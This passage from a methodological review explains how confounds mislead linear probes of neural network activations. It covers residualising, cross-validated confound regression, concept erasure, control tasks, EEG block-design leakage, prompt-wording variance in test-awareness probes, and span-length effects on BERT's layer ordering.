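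The design therefore does not make number independent of total area. If log number and log size vary independently and by the same amount, log number still has a correlation of 0.71 with log total area, so a probe that reads only total area accounts for half the variance in log number. But a regression on the three coordinates can still tell the features apart. The coefficients for number and size are equal if the response depends only on total area, and the size coefficient is zero if the response depends only on number.

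Park and colleagues applied this test to an untrained one-layer network whose units respond to spots that contrast with their surroundings, at six scales. The summed response rose equally with number and size, so it tracked total area. The researchers then added divisive normalisation, which divides each unit's response by the combined activity of its neighbours. The coefficients became 13.7 for number, 1.5 for size and 0.8 for spacing. The ratio of number to size is now about nine to one. A response that tracked total perimeter would have a ratio of three to one, so number describes this response better than either total area or total perimeter.

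### Claims about number detectors

In 2019 Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained only to recognise objects contained units that each responded most to a particular number of dots. They used several sets of pictures, including one with constant total area, and counted a unit as a number detector if number had a significant effect on its response and picture set did not. The second condition treats a non-significant difference as no difference, which is the same mistake researchers make when they use significance tests to match word lists. Zhang and Wu replied in 2020 that the sample of pictures was too small for so many units, and that the same analysis would find number detectors in a network with random weights.

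Park and colleagues cite a later study that did find sensitivity to number in an untrained AlexNet, and their own network was also untrained. Units that respond to number are therefore weak evidence that a network learned about number from recognising objects, because their response may come from the architecture.

DeWind also applied his method to the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the upper back part of the brain that researchers have often linked to number. He found neurons there in monkeys that encoded number, but equal proportions encoded many other visual features, so he concluded that the area does not specialise in number. A classifier using the neurons that encoded more than number told the pictures apart better than one using the neurons that encoded only number.

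A similar problem arises when probing for the number of dots in a picture. If a network's activations contain the logarithms of the total area and the area of each dot, a linear probe can subtract the second from the first and recover the logarithm of the number exactly. No set of dot pictures can show whether the network also computes number separately, because the probe's answer would be the same either way. To find out, researchers have to look at how individual units respond, or change one quantity inside the network and observe its output.

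### Subtracting a confound

Other confounds could vary freely in principle, but the researcher doesn't control them. *Family lexicon* compares language models with brain responses to the names of people and places, some famous and some known personally to the participant. The researchers could choose famous names by length but not the names of a participant's friends, so they removed the effect of name length statistically.

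The usual method is residualising. Let H be a table of activations with one row per stimulus, and let C be a table of confounds with the same rows, one column per confound and an extra column of ones. A linear regression predicts H from C, and the researcher subtracts the prediction:

R = H − C(C′C)⁻¹C′H

The prime mark means that rows and columns swap places. For a single confound such as length, this fits a straight line relating length to each activation and keeps only the distance from the line. The researcher then trains the probe on R. Multiplying both sides by C′ gives

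C′R = C′H − C′C(C′C)⁻¹C′H = C′H − C′H = 0

so no residual activation has any linear correlation with any of the confounds.

The same equation limits what residualising can do. Suppose that the labels y, coded 0 and 1, are a linear function of the confounds, so that y = Ca for some list of weights a. Then

y′R = a′C′R = 0

The left side is the sum of the residuals over all items labelled 1, so their average is zero. Because C contains a column of ones, the residuals of all items also sum to zero, so the residuals of the items labelled 0 average zero too. The two class averages are therefore equal, whatever the activations contained. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each class.

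A linear probe can then learn nothing about the label. Logistic regression, the most common kind, can start with all weights at zero and a constant that gives every item the probability p, the share of items labelled 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the sum of (p − y)R over all items, which is zero. Because the loss is convex, no other weights do better, so the probe gives every item the same probability and its accuracy is about chance.

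For example, suppose every true statement in a dataset has eight words and every false one has six. The label is then (length − 6)/2, so removing length also removes truth, even from a network that represents truth perfectly. Removing yes-or-no codes for country likewise removes continent, and removing codes for source dataset removes reasoning type if each type comes from its own dataset. We therefore cannot infer anything about the network from a probe that scores at chance after such a correction.

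### When the correlation is high but not perfect

Suppose again that the activations are h = Au + Bv + noise, where A and B are each +1 or −1 equally often and have correlation r. Regressing h on B gives the coefficient v + ru, because the regression credits B with the part of A's effect that varies with it. The residual is

h − B(v + ru) = (A − rB)u + noise

At r = 0.9, A's signal shrinks to a tenth of its size on the 95% of items where A and B agree, and nearly doubles on the other 5%. The table shows the accuracy of a probe along u when the noise's standard deviation is half the length of u.

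| Correlation between A and B | Items on which they disagree | Accuracy for A after removing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 88.1% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 69.0% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 50.0% |

The network represents A equally well in every row, so the correction alone causes the drop from 98% to 60%. Such a drop could easily be mistaken for proof that the probe had mostly been decoding B. At r = 0.9, accuracy is close to 100% on the items where A and B disagree but only 58% on the rest, so researchers should report the two groups separately.

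Residualising can also remove too little. If B accounts for only 80% of the variance in the researcher's measure of it, and the rest is noise, then 20% of B's contribution to the difference between the class averages remains after the correction, and a probe could succeed on a network that represents only B. This could happen when a researcher estimates word frequency from different text than the network was trained on.

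Linear regression also leaves nonlinear relationships in place. Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, recorded brain activity while people tracked the proportion p of dots that had one colour, to test whether the brain also encodes the uncertainty p(1 − p), which is highest when half the dots have each colour. Uncertainty depends entirely on p, yet the linear correlation between them is zero if the proportions are spread symmetrically around one half. A linear probe therefore cannot predict uncertainty from a signal proportional to p, but a nonlinear probe could.

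Ren and colleagues also had a confound between p, the proportion of orange dots, and the number of orange dots, which equals p times the total. They varied the total independently of p, which kept the correlation between p and the number of dots in each colour below 0.5. Before decoding, they used regression to remove eight confounds from the brain signals.

### Tests of these corrections on brain scans

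Neuroscientists who decode traits or perceptions from brain scans use the same corrections. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, compared them by decoding gender from scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone predicted gender with an F1 score (a measure of classification performance) of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. The researchers wanted to know how well they could decode gender from anatomy other than brain size.

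They first discarded participants until brain size and gender no longer correlated significantly. This removed 46% of the participants for one type of scan and 40% for the other. They expected performance to drop, but in many of the analyses it rose. The discarded participants were harder to classify than the ones they kept. To illustrate the effect, they simulated 1,000 datasets and picked the one with the largest improvement, from 0.589 to 0.801. In that dataset, the classifier was wrong on 75% of the discarded items and 20% of the retained ones.

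Snoek and colleagues argue that this bias also affects designs balanced in advance, which would make it a problem for crossing and matching in general. Their simulations suggest a narrower conclusion. When the data contained almost no true signal, performance after discarding items stayed at chance, so the procedure exaggerated an existing effect but did not create one. They also object more broadly that a balanced sample does not represent the population. This matters more for predicting a new person's gender from a brain scan than for a probing study that asks whether activations carry A when B is held fixed, although the probe's reported accuracy may not apply to ordinary text.

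Discarding items can also hide an effect. In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the influence of sex and recruitment site. Discarding participants removed between 100 and 250 people from the training data, and the main result was no longer significant. They instead repeated participants from the smaller groups, in the training data only. They also tried removing the confounds with linear regression, but nonlinear classifiers could sometimes still detect them.

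The second correction Snoek and colleagues tested was to regress the confound out of the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Performance fell significantly below chance in every analysis of one type of scan and in some analyses of the other. When they then simulated pure noise with 1,000 features and a confound that matched the labels perfectly, accuracy after this correction was 0%.

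This result follows from y′R = 0. When the confound determines the labels, the residuals of each class sum to zero over the whole dataset. In ten-fold cross-validation, nine tenths of each class are in the training set, so if the training items of one class happen to average slightly above zero along some direction, the test items of that class must average nine times as far below zero. The probe learns the small chance difference in the training set, but that difference is reversed in the test set. With more features, the probe can combine more of these differences, so accuracy falls further.

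The remedy is to estimate the regression from the training items alone and apply it to both sets:

β = (C′C)⁻¹C′H, using training items only

R(test) = H(test) − C(test)β

With this change, accuracy on simulated noise was at chance at every confound strength. On the real scans, performance was lower than without correction but still significantly above chance. The 2019 journal version calls the method cross-validated confound regression and concludes that, of the methods tested, only it appears to control for confounds appropriately. The method does not help when the confound determines the label, because the class averages are then the same in the training set.

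Residualising the whole dataset may have produced at least one misleading finding. In 2013, Todd and colleagues reported that they could decode which rule a person was following from many parts of the brain, but not after they regressed out reaction time using the whole dataset. In 2014, Woolgar and colleagues controlled for reaction time at an earlier stage of the analysis and found widespread decoding. Snoek and colleagues suggest that bias from whole-dataset regression could explain the 2013 result, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

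More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, tested both versions of the regression by training classifiers to predict sex from the resting brain activity of 377 people, controlling for brain size and age, and then testing them on 54 others. Scores from the cross-validated version were closer to performance on the new people. They also tested 484 people from another project, which used different scanners and had a much wider range of ages, and four ways of removing the confounds from this sample gave mixed results. A probing study that fits its regression on encyclopedia sentences and tests on social media posts would face the same problem, because length may affect the activations differently in the two kinds of text.

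### Measuring what the activations add

A researcher can also keep the confound and give it to the probe as an extra input. The accuracy of the combined probe is not informative by itself, because it may come from either source. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the combined probe with one that receives only the confound:

gain = L(C) − L(C, H)

L is the average loss on held-out items, in bits, and is lower when the probe gives the correct labels a higher probability. Suppose A and B agree on 95% of items. Knowing B then reduces the uncertainty about A from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. If the network represents only B, an ordinary probe recovers 0.71 bits about A and appears successful, but the gain is zero. If the network represents A perfectly, the gain is 0.29 bits. If A and B agree on every item, B alone already gives the right answer, so the gain is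 zero for any network.

Hewitt and colleagues used a word's context-free vector as C and asked what each layer adds to it. They found that information about properties such as part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought. The "confound" here is what one can predict from the word alone, so C need not be a simple measurement such as length.

The gain also includes information that helps only in combination with C, which can be misleading when properties are linked by definition. Suppose C is log total area and the activations contain only log dot area. Together they determine number exactly, so the gain is large even though the network represents only dot size. If C includes both areas, the gain is zero for every network, including one that counts. Conditional probing therefore can't show whether a network represents number separately from area.

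### Erasing a property from the activations

Residualising requires the confound's value for every item, including the test items. Concept erasure instead uses labelled examples to learn a fixed change to the activations, which a researcher can then apply to unlabelled inputs. The repeated deletion used in amnesic probing is one form of concept erasure. LEACE, a newer method (Belrose et al., 2023), calculates in one step the smallest change that makes the class averages equal. No linear probe can then predict the class with lower loss than a constant guess, for the same reason as with residualising.

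Erasing B from a dataset in which A and B are correlated also changes A. After a complete linear erasure, nothing that a linear probe can read is correlated with B. The only mixtures of A and B that meet this condition are multiples of A − rB, where r is the correlation between A and B, so anything that remains of A comes with a negative share of B. At r = 0.9, a classifier that originally used only A would depend on B almost as much as on A after the erasure. LEACE makes the smallest possible change but still has this problem, which comes from the correlation in the examples. A researcher can avoid it by learning the erasure from crossed data, in which r is zero.

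Kumar and colleagues, who had shown that a probe can score above chance on a concept that is absent from the activations, also proved that repeated deletion can mix two properties in this way. They measured the effect in a classifier that detected whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen". They trained it to ignore sentence length, then tried to delete length using data in which length and the presence of a number word agreed on 80% of items. A common rule is to stop deleting when the classifier's accuracy starts to fall, but by then the deletion had made this classifier rely more on length. Changing a sentence's length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the deletion.

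Another approach, adversarial removal, trains a network to hide the unwanted concept from a second classifier, as Ravichander and colleagues did with the letter *c*. Kumar and colleagues found that this did not fully remove the concept in any of the four datasets they tested, and that it could make a classifier start using a concept it had ignored. The second classifier's accuracy is also a poor measure of whether removal worked. If the main task and the concept agree on 80% of items, successful removal would give an accuracy of about 80%, but the same accuracy can occur when the concept is still there.

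Penalising overlap between concept directions does not solve the problem either. Erogullari and colleagues, who did this for neckties and moustaches, also tried it on generated pictures of birds in which each type of beak appeared with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. The penalty made the directions for the different body parts almost exactly perpendicular, with little loss of AUROC. But this does not prove that each direction represents only its own concept, because the network may store two concepts at some other angle. The researchers also note that too strong a penalty can produce perpendicular directions that have nothing to do with the concepts.

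Kumar and colleagues propose checking the result on the items where the main task and the concept disagree:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / accuracy of a clean classifier|

The score compares the accuracy of two classifiers on only the items where the task label and the concept disagree. One is the classifier being tested, and the other is a clean classifier, trained on data in which the concept has a single value. If the tested classifier gets 25% of these items right and the clean one gets 90%, the score is 1 − 0.25/0.90, or about 0.72. A classifier that does not use the concept should score close to zero. The score for probes is defined the same way, with the roles of task and concept reversed. The score can't be calculated for a dataset in which the task label and the concept always agree.

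## How can a researcher tell whether a confound remains?

A probe can still rely on a confound after the researcher has balanced the dataset or applied a statistical correction, because the researcher may have measured the confound badly or never thought of it. The main checks are to predict the label from the suspected confound alone, probe a network that has not learned the property, test the probe on data from a new source, or test it on items where the confound predicts the wrong label.

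### Predicting the label without the network

The easiest check is to train a classifier on simple features of the stimuli, such as length or vocabulary, and measure how well it predicts the label. This requires no activations. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applies this check to 400 prompts used to study test awareness. The prompts labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. Length alone separated them with an AUROC of only 0.595, but a classifier with 725 word features reached 0.993. Words like "choice" and "would" predicted the testing label, while "write" and "message" predicted deployment. With randomly shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.515, so overfitting does not explain the result.

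A high score means a probe could succeed by using the confound, but it may still be using the target property. A low score rules out only the features that the classifier received. If Noël had checked only length, the difference in wording would have gone unnoticed.

Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can overstate what the network contributes, and adding more surface features can make the error worse. *Excess Separability* demonstrates this using simulated data with no real effect. Enlarging the set of surface features from 96 to 1,200 lowered the surface classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, because it had more weights to estimate from the same items. This increased the probe's apparent advantage. A test based on the largest advantage at any layer reported a nonexistent effect in 99% of runs, compared with 3% for the smaller set.

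### Probing word vectors and untrained networks

Before its first layer, a language model represents each token by a vector that is the same in every context. A probe trained on these vectors shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the label. An untrained model is a slightly stronger baseline, because its random weights mix information from neighbouring words but don't reflect anything learned about how words combine.

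*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with an untrained baseline network that receives ELMo's word vectors. Linear probes identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from the untrained network, so almost all of this accuracy was available before the network had learned to use context. Training made more difference on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, where probes reached 89.7% from the first layer and 79.9% from the untrained network.

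These baselines miss any confound that a network has to learn to compute. For example, an untrained network cannot estimate how probable a sentence is, so a truth probe that detects probability could easily beat both baselines. Equal scores on the trained and untrained networks are also hard to interpret, because the probe may use word identity in the untrained network and a learned representation of grammar in the trained one.

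### Holding out a source or a combination

The researcher can also train a probe on some sources, or some combinations of properties, and test it on others. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this with 25 reasoning tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step, then copied the activations at each step into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each set of activations by whether that answer was correct. Linear probes predicted these labels for new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

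For each model, a probe trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. The scores were lower, however, averaging 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen when the two tasks shared a reasoning type, and 0.65 and 0.62 when they did not.

Transfer like this rules out confounds that exist in only one task, but a confound shared by all the tasks would transfer too. Position could be such a confound, because activations from early in the reasoning produced the right answer more often than later ones. A drop in accuracy on a new task is also ambiguous, because the probe may have relied on something specific to its training task, or the network may represent the property differently in the new one. The result is easier to interpret if the researcher has measured how the suspected confound relates to the label in both tasks.

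### Reversing the confound

A probe that relies on a confound will score below chance on test items where the confound predicts the wrong answer. A below-chance score is more informative than a score at chance, which could also mean that the probe found nothing. For truth probes, adding "not" to statements about cities produces such items, because it reverses the correlation between truth and probability.

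A score above chance does not rule out a confound, though. Suppose again that the activations are h = Au + Bv + noise, that A and B agree on 90% of the training items, and that the probe uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy on A when the noise in every direction has a standard deviation half the length of the longer of u and v.

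| What the activations represent | Same mixture as in training | Crossed items | Reversed items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| A, and B half as strongly | 98.1% | 95.9% | 93.1% |
| A and B equally strongly | 96.0% | 81.0% | 62.3% |
| B only | 88.2% | 50.0% | 2.3% |

When the network represents both properties equally strongly, the probe depends heavily on B but still gets 62% of the reversed items right. Its accuracy falls below 50% only if B accounts for more than 1.25 times as much variance as A. A researcher can detect the reliance on B better by comparing accuracy on items where A and B agree with accuracy on items where they disagree. In the third row, these accuracies are 99.8% and 62.3%. However, reversed items are often unusual sentences, so part of such a gap may arise because they are harder to classify.

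This test works only for confounds the researcher has named, and only if reversed items exist. If none exist, the researcher may have to collect new data, as happened in a dispute about brain recordings.

### How a confound can leak through the split

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a classifier could use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity on the scalp, to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Six people each saw 2,000 images for half a second per image, with all 50 images of one kind in a single block. The researchers split the images so that every block contributed to both the training and the test set.

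EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together in time resemble one another whatever the person is looking at. When each kind of object is shown in its own block, a classifier could therefore recognise the block instead of the object. Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. The preprint, *Training on the test set?* (2018), reports that the original type of classifier still reached 92.9% accuracy when given a single millisecond of each recording, which contains nothing about how the brain's response unfolds. When they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about 3%. That drop alone would not show that the classifier had relied on the block, because brain signals also differ between people.

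The decisive evidence came from new recordings of six people. When the images appeared in random order, every classifier performed at chance. Li and colleagues then gave each block of randomly ordered images a label unrelated to what the images showed. Classifiers predicted these labels almost perfectly when the recordings were not filtered to remove slow drift. The confound alone was therefore enough to produce the original result.

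They also recorded one person three times with images grouped by kind of object, twice with the groups in the same order and once in a different order. Classifiers trained on one unfiltered recording stayed above chance on another with the same order, although accuracy dropped sharply. They fell to chance on the recording with a different order. Repeating the order kept each kind of object at the same point in the session, so testing on a separate recording did not remove the confound.

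The original researchers replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated the original figure, but reported about 50% accuracy after filtering. They argued that little drift remained, because classifiers could barely identify which block came before or after a recording of a blank screen. They also attributed their critics' results to sessions of more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, which could have left participants inattentive. But when Palazzo and colleagues themselves showed images in random order in sessions half as long, object classification was again at chance.

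Later results also support the critics. *Confounds in the Data* reports near-chance accuracy for eight types of classifier on randomised recordings. In *NeuroStream*, Abdelmagid, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) reached 71.25% accuracy on the original dataset with the usual split. When they withheld the sessions that contained the tested classes, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the most common class. *Align and Fuse* reports a smaller drop, from 63.46% to 42.15%, when the training images came from the start of each block and the test images from the end. Each block still supplied both training and test images, so drift could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

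No split within one person's original recordings could have solved the problem, because each kind of object had only one block. Putting that block in the test set would have left the classifier with no training examples of that kind of object. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* recommends randomising the order of individual trials where possible. If an experiment needs blocks, the paper suggests using many short ones and accounting for them when splitting the data.

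In a frozen language network, items from the same passage, template or conversation have similar activations. If they also share a label, a probe can label a test item by its similarity to training items from the same source. This is why Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the activations from a question on the same side of the train-test split.

### What control tasks measure

A control task addresses a different worry, that the probe has learned the labels itself instead of finding them in the activations. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 tags used in the real task. Each word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so a probe could predict the tags only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

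| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large multilayer probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from memorising words. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units made memorisation harder and kept nearly all the accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to regularise probes, did not help, leaving selectivity at 4.1 points.

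Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 points on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, rather than because that layer represents grammar better. An accompanying article, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, cautions that the scores are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

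Comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random labels does not reveal a confound in the real labels. On the biographies of male professors and female nurses, for example, a probe would score nearly 100% with the real labels and about 50% with random ones, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) would be almost 50 points whether it read profession or gender.

Control accuracy also depends on the activations being probed, not just on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.8% on GPT-2 to 35.8% on the copy, and a multilayer probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. The probe has to identify each word to predict its random tag, and some activations make this easier than others.

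Selectivity can mislead, as it does for the method that trains a prefix to make GPT-2 output the tags itself. On the trained model, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points, which suggests that it memorises the most. But with random weights it reached only 13.1% accuracy on the real tags, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the linear and multilayer probes reached 38.8% and 47.9%. A difference in selectivity between two layers or networks may therefore reflect how clearly they represent word identity.

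A control task with shuffled labels can detect a confound if the shuffling preserves the link between the confound and the label. To test whether their probes were just detecting position, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, so each position kept its original success rate. A probe that relied on position alone would do as well on these labels as on the real ones. But the control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, about 0.28 and 0.26 below the real probes.

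Position therefore cannot explain most of the result. But shuffling labels at each position also mixes them between questions, which removes any link between the label and question difficulty. The real probes could have used that link. To test for it, the researchers would have to shuffle labels among questions of similar difficulty. The same approach works for any confound that a researcher can measure and use to group the examples, provided each group contains both labels.

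### Stimuli and prompts are a sample

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the result may depend on the particular wording that the researcher chose. A thousand sentences from one template are not a thousand independent observations, because anything peculiar to the template affects them all. Suppose n items come equally from several templates, with m items each, and that the scores of two items from the same template have a correlation of ρ. The average score is then as precise as one from

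n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. With 1,000 items from five templates and ρ = 0.1, this is only 48. Adding items to those five templates can never raise it above 50, whereas spreading the original 1,000 over 100 templates raises it to 526.

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested whether their results would hold for new participants, but not whether they would hold for words other than the ones used. Judd, Westfall and Kenny set out a general statistical treatment in 2012. Noël applies the same reasoning to the prompts that researchers use to find a direction in a network's activations.

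To measure test awareness, researchers often take a model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract its average activations on prompts that look like ordinary use. They then score how well the resulting direction separates other prompts, and compare scores across models. Two published studies reached opposite conclusions about whether these scores rise with model size.

Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and crossed them to make 36 pairs, keeping the task inside each prompt identical. For each pair, Noël computed a direction in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and scored it on the same 400 items. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The results of both published studies fall within this range.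 Changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

Correlations across four models are often large by chance. But when Noël recalculated the slopes on separate halves of the items, they agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.874. So the slopes depended mainly on the wording of the prompts, and much less on which items Noël scored. Similarly, two directions from the same pair of framings but different items were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), while directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37.

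Differences between the models accounted for just 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest came from different prompts ranking the models differently. To find out how much more data would help, Noël calculated the reliability of a comparison between models:

reliability = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mp)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn))

Here σ²(m) is the variance between models, σ²(mp) measures how much the differences between models change from prompt to prompt, σ²(mi) measures how much they change between groups of items, and σ²(res) is the remaining variance. k is the number of prompt pairs and n is the number of item groups. With one prompt pair and one item group, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because the term for prompts would stay the same. Unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional target of 0.80. If the models differed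 as much as published scores suggest, about nine prompt pairs would reach that target.

Noël also used a version of the control task to measure how well a meaningless direction scores. Even a random direction scores above zero, because the usual score is the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. After Noël randomised the labels that gave the directions in one of the published studies their meaning, the directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The score also ignores whether AUROC is above or below 0.5, so it hides the below-chance results that would expose a misleading confound.

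The exact figures depend on the 36 pairs that Noël wrote and on only four models. In two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the correlation with size also changed sign from prompt to prompt, but reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. When Noël varied choices that published descriptions often leave out, such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging, those choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

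## Does BERT process syntax before meaning, or short spans before long ones?

The choice of stimuli affects comparisons between layers as much as comparisons between models. The best-known case concerns BERT. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that its layers follow the order of steps in older language software. That software labelled each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, identified who did what to whom, and then linked pronouns to the things they refer to. The paper claimed that BERT follows this order on average, though individual sentences could depart from it.

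### Assigning a layer to a task

The evidence came from edge probing, in which a probe receives the activations for one or two spans of text but not for the rest of the sentence. For dependency parsing, the probe receives two words and predicts the grammatical relation between them, such as subject. For named-entity recognition, it receives one span and predicts whether it names a person, an organisation or something else. The other six tasks covered parts of speech, phrase types, semantic roles (who did what), coreference (whether two spans refer to the same thing), semantic proto-roles (for example, whether a participant was aware of the event) and relations between two nouns.

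For each task, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. The first received only the word vectors, which count as layer 0, and each later probe received one more layer. If Score(l) is the score with all layers up to l, then layer l contributes

Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)

and the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these contributions:

expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

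Here are invented scores for a network with four layers:

| Task | Layer 0 only | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 70 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 1.7 |
| Coreference | 60 | 62 | 66 | 74 | 80 | 2.9 |

For parts of speech, the four layers add 12, 4, 2 and 2 points, so the expected layer is (12 + 8 + 6 + 8)/20 = 1.7. The score depends on how the gains are distributed across layers, not on their total size. If the word vectors alone gave 89% and layer 4 raised this to 90%, the expected layer would be 4, even though the network had added only one point.

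### How length can reverse the order

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) suspected that the order partly reflected how much text each task covers. They defined context length as the distance between the first and last token that a prediction involves. If each word is one token, linking "dog" to "barks" in "The dog in the garden barks" has a context length of 4, and a one-word name has a context length of 0.

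They studied seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech, in a 12-layer version of BERT. They first computed the expected layer using only short examples, then gradually added longer ones, and the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. The network and the probes stayed the same throughout, so the longer examples caused the rise.

To control for length, they next divided each test set into bins by context length (0–2, 3–5, 6–8, and 9 or more). Dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than named-entity recognition in every bin. But when they compared dependencies of length 9 or more with names of length 3 to 5, dependency parsing had the higher expected layer.

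Slobodkin and colleagues chose those lengths as an extreme case, but less extreme differences can have the same effect. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Task | Expected layer, short spans | Expected layer, long spans | Share of short spans | Expected layer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 3 | 6 | 40% | 4.8 |
| Named-entity recognition | 4 | 8 | 90% | 4.4 |

Dependency parsing comes earlier among short spans and among long spans, but later overall because most of its examples have long spans. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

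The overall figures in the table assume that the network's layers improve the score equally for short and long spans. More generally, if the score is accuracy, a bin's weight is its share of the items, p, times its total gain from all layers, G:

overall expected layer = Σ p·G·E / Σ p·G

Here E is the expected layer within the bin, and the sums run over the bins. If the word vectors already give all the right answers in a bin, its gain is zero, so it doesn't affect the result, however many items it contains.

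### Giving two tasks the same lengths

To compare tasks at equal lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues used the natural direct effect, a measure from causal analysis. It takes the difference between two tasks in each bin and averages these differences using the length distribution of one of the tasks:

NDE = Σ [E(task 2, bin) − E(task 1, bin)] × P(bin | task 1)

In the invented example, the overall difference puts dependency parsing 0.4 layers after named-entity recognition. If both tasks are weighted by the lengths of the named entities, the average layer for dependency parsing falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3, which is 1.1 layers before named-entity recognition. If both are weighted by the lengths of the dependencies, the average for named-entity recognition rises to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4, which puts dependency parsing 1.6 layers earlier. The size of the difference therefore depends on which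 length distribution the researcher chooses, and Slobodkin and colleagues calculated both differences for every pair of tasks.

On the real data, imposing equal span lengths changed the difference between two tasks by up to 1.24 layers, about a tenth of the network's depth. That change made one difference more than 50 times larger, so it must have started at about 0.02 layers. Another difference shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%. For some pairs, the order of the two tasks depended on which task's span lengths the researchers used.

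They also calculated how far each task's expected layer could move under any distribution of lengths. By combining these ranges, they found 196 possible rankings of the seven tasks. The data therefore exclude 96% of the 5,040 conceivable rankings, but leave many more than the single order researchers often describe. The count allows each task to have a different length distribution, and there would probably be far fewer possible rankings if all seven had to share one.

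### What survives of the 2019 claim

Slobodkin and colleagues confirmed the original measurements but dispute the interpretation that a task's layer depends on whether the task is lexical, syntactic or semantic. The measurements alone do not establish this interpretation, because a dataset with different span lengths could have put the tasks in a different order.

In their two worked examples, however, controlling for length strengthens the case for syntax before meaning. The classical pipeline puts named-entity recognition after parsing, and they found this order in every length bin. Tenney and colleagues had themselves attributed the low expected layer of named entities to the many examples that need little context. Semantic roles also had a higher expected layer than phrase types in every bin, as the pipeline predicts. This order reversed only when short semantic roles were combined with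 long phrases.

Whether to control for length depends on the research question. Coreference often connects distant words, which is part of what makes it hard. A study of where BERT resolves pronouns in ordinary text should therefore keep the ordinary distances, but testing the claim that BERT handles coreference late because it concerns meaning requires a comparison with syntactic links of the same length. Slobodkin and colleagues accordingly treat length as a mediator, a variable through which the task affects the layer, and recommend reporting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths.

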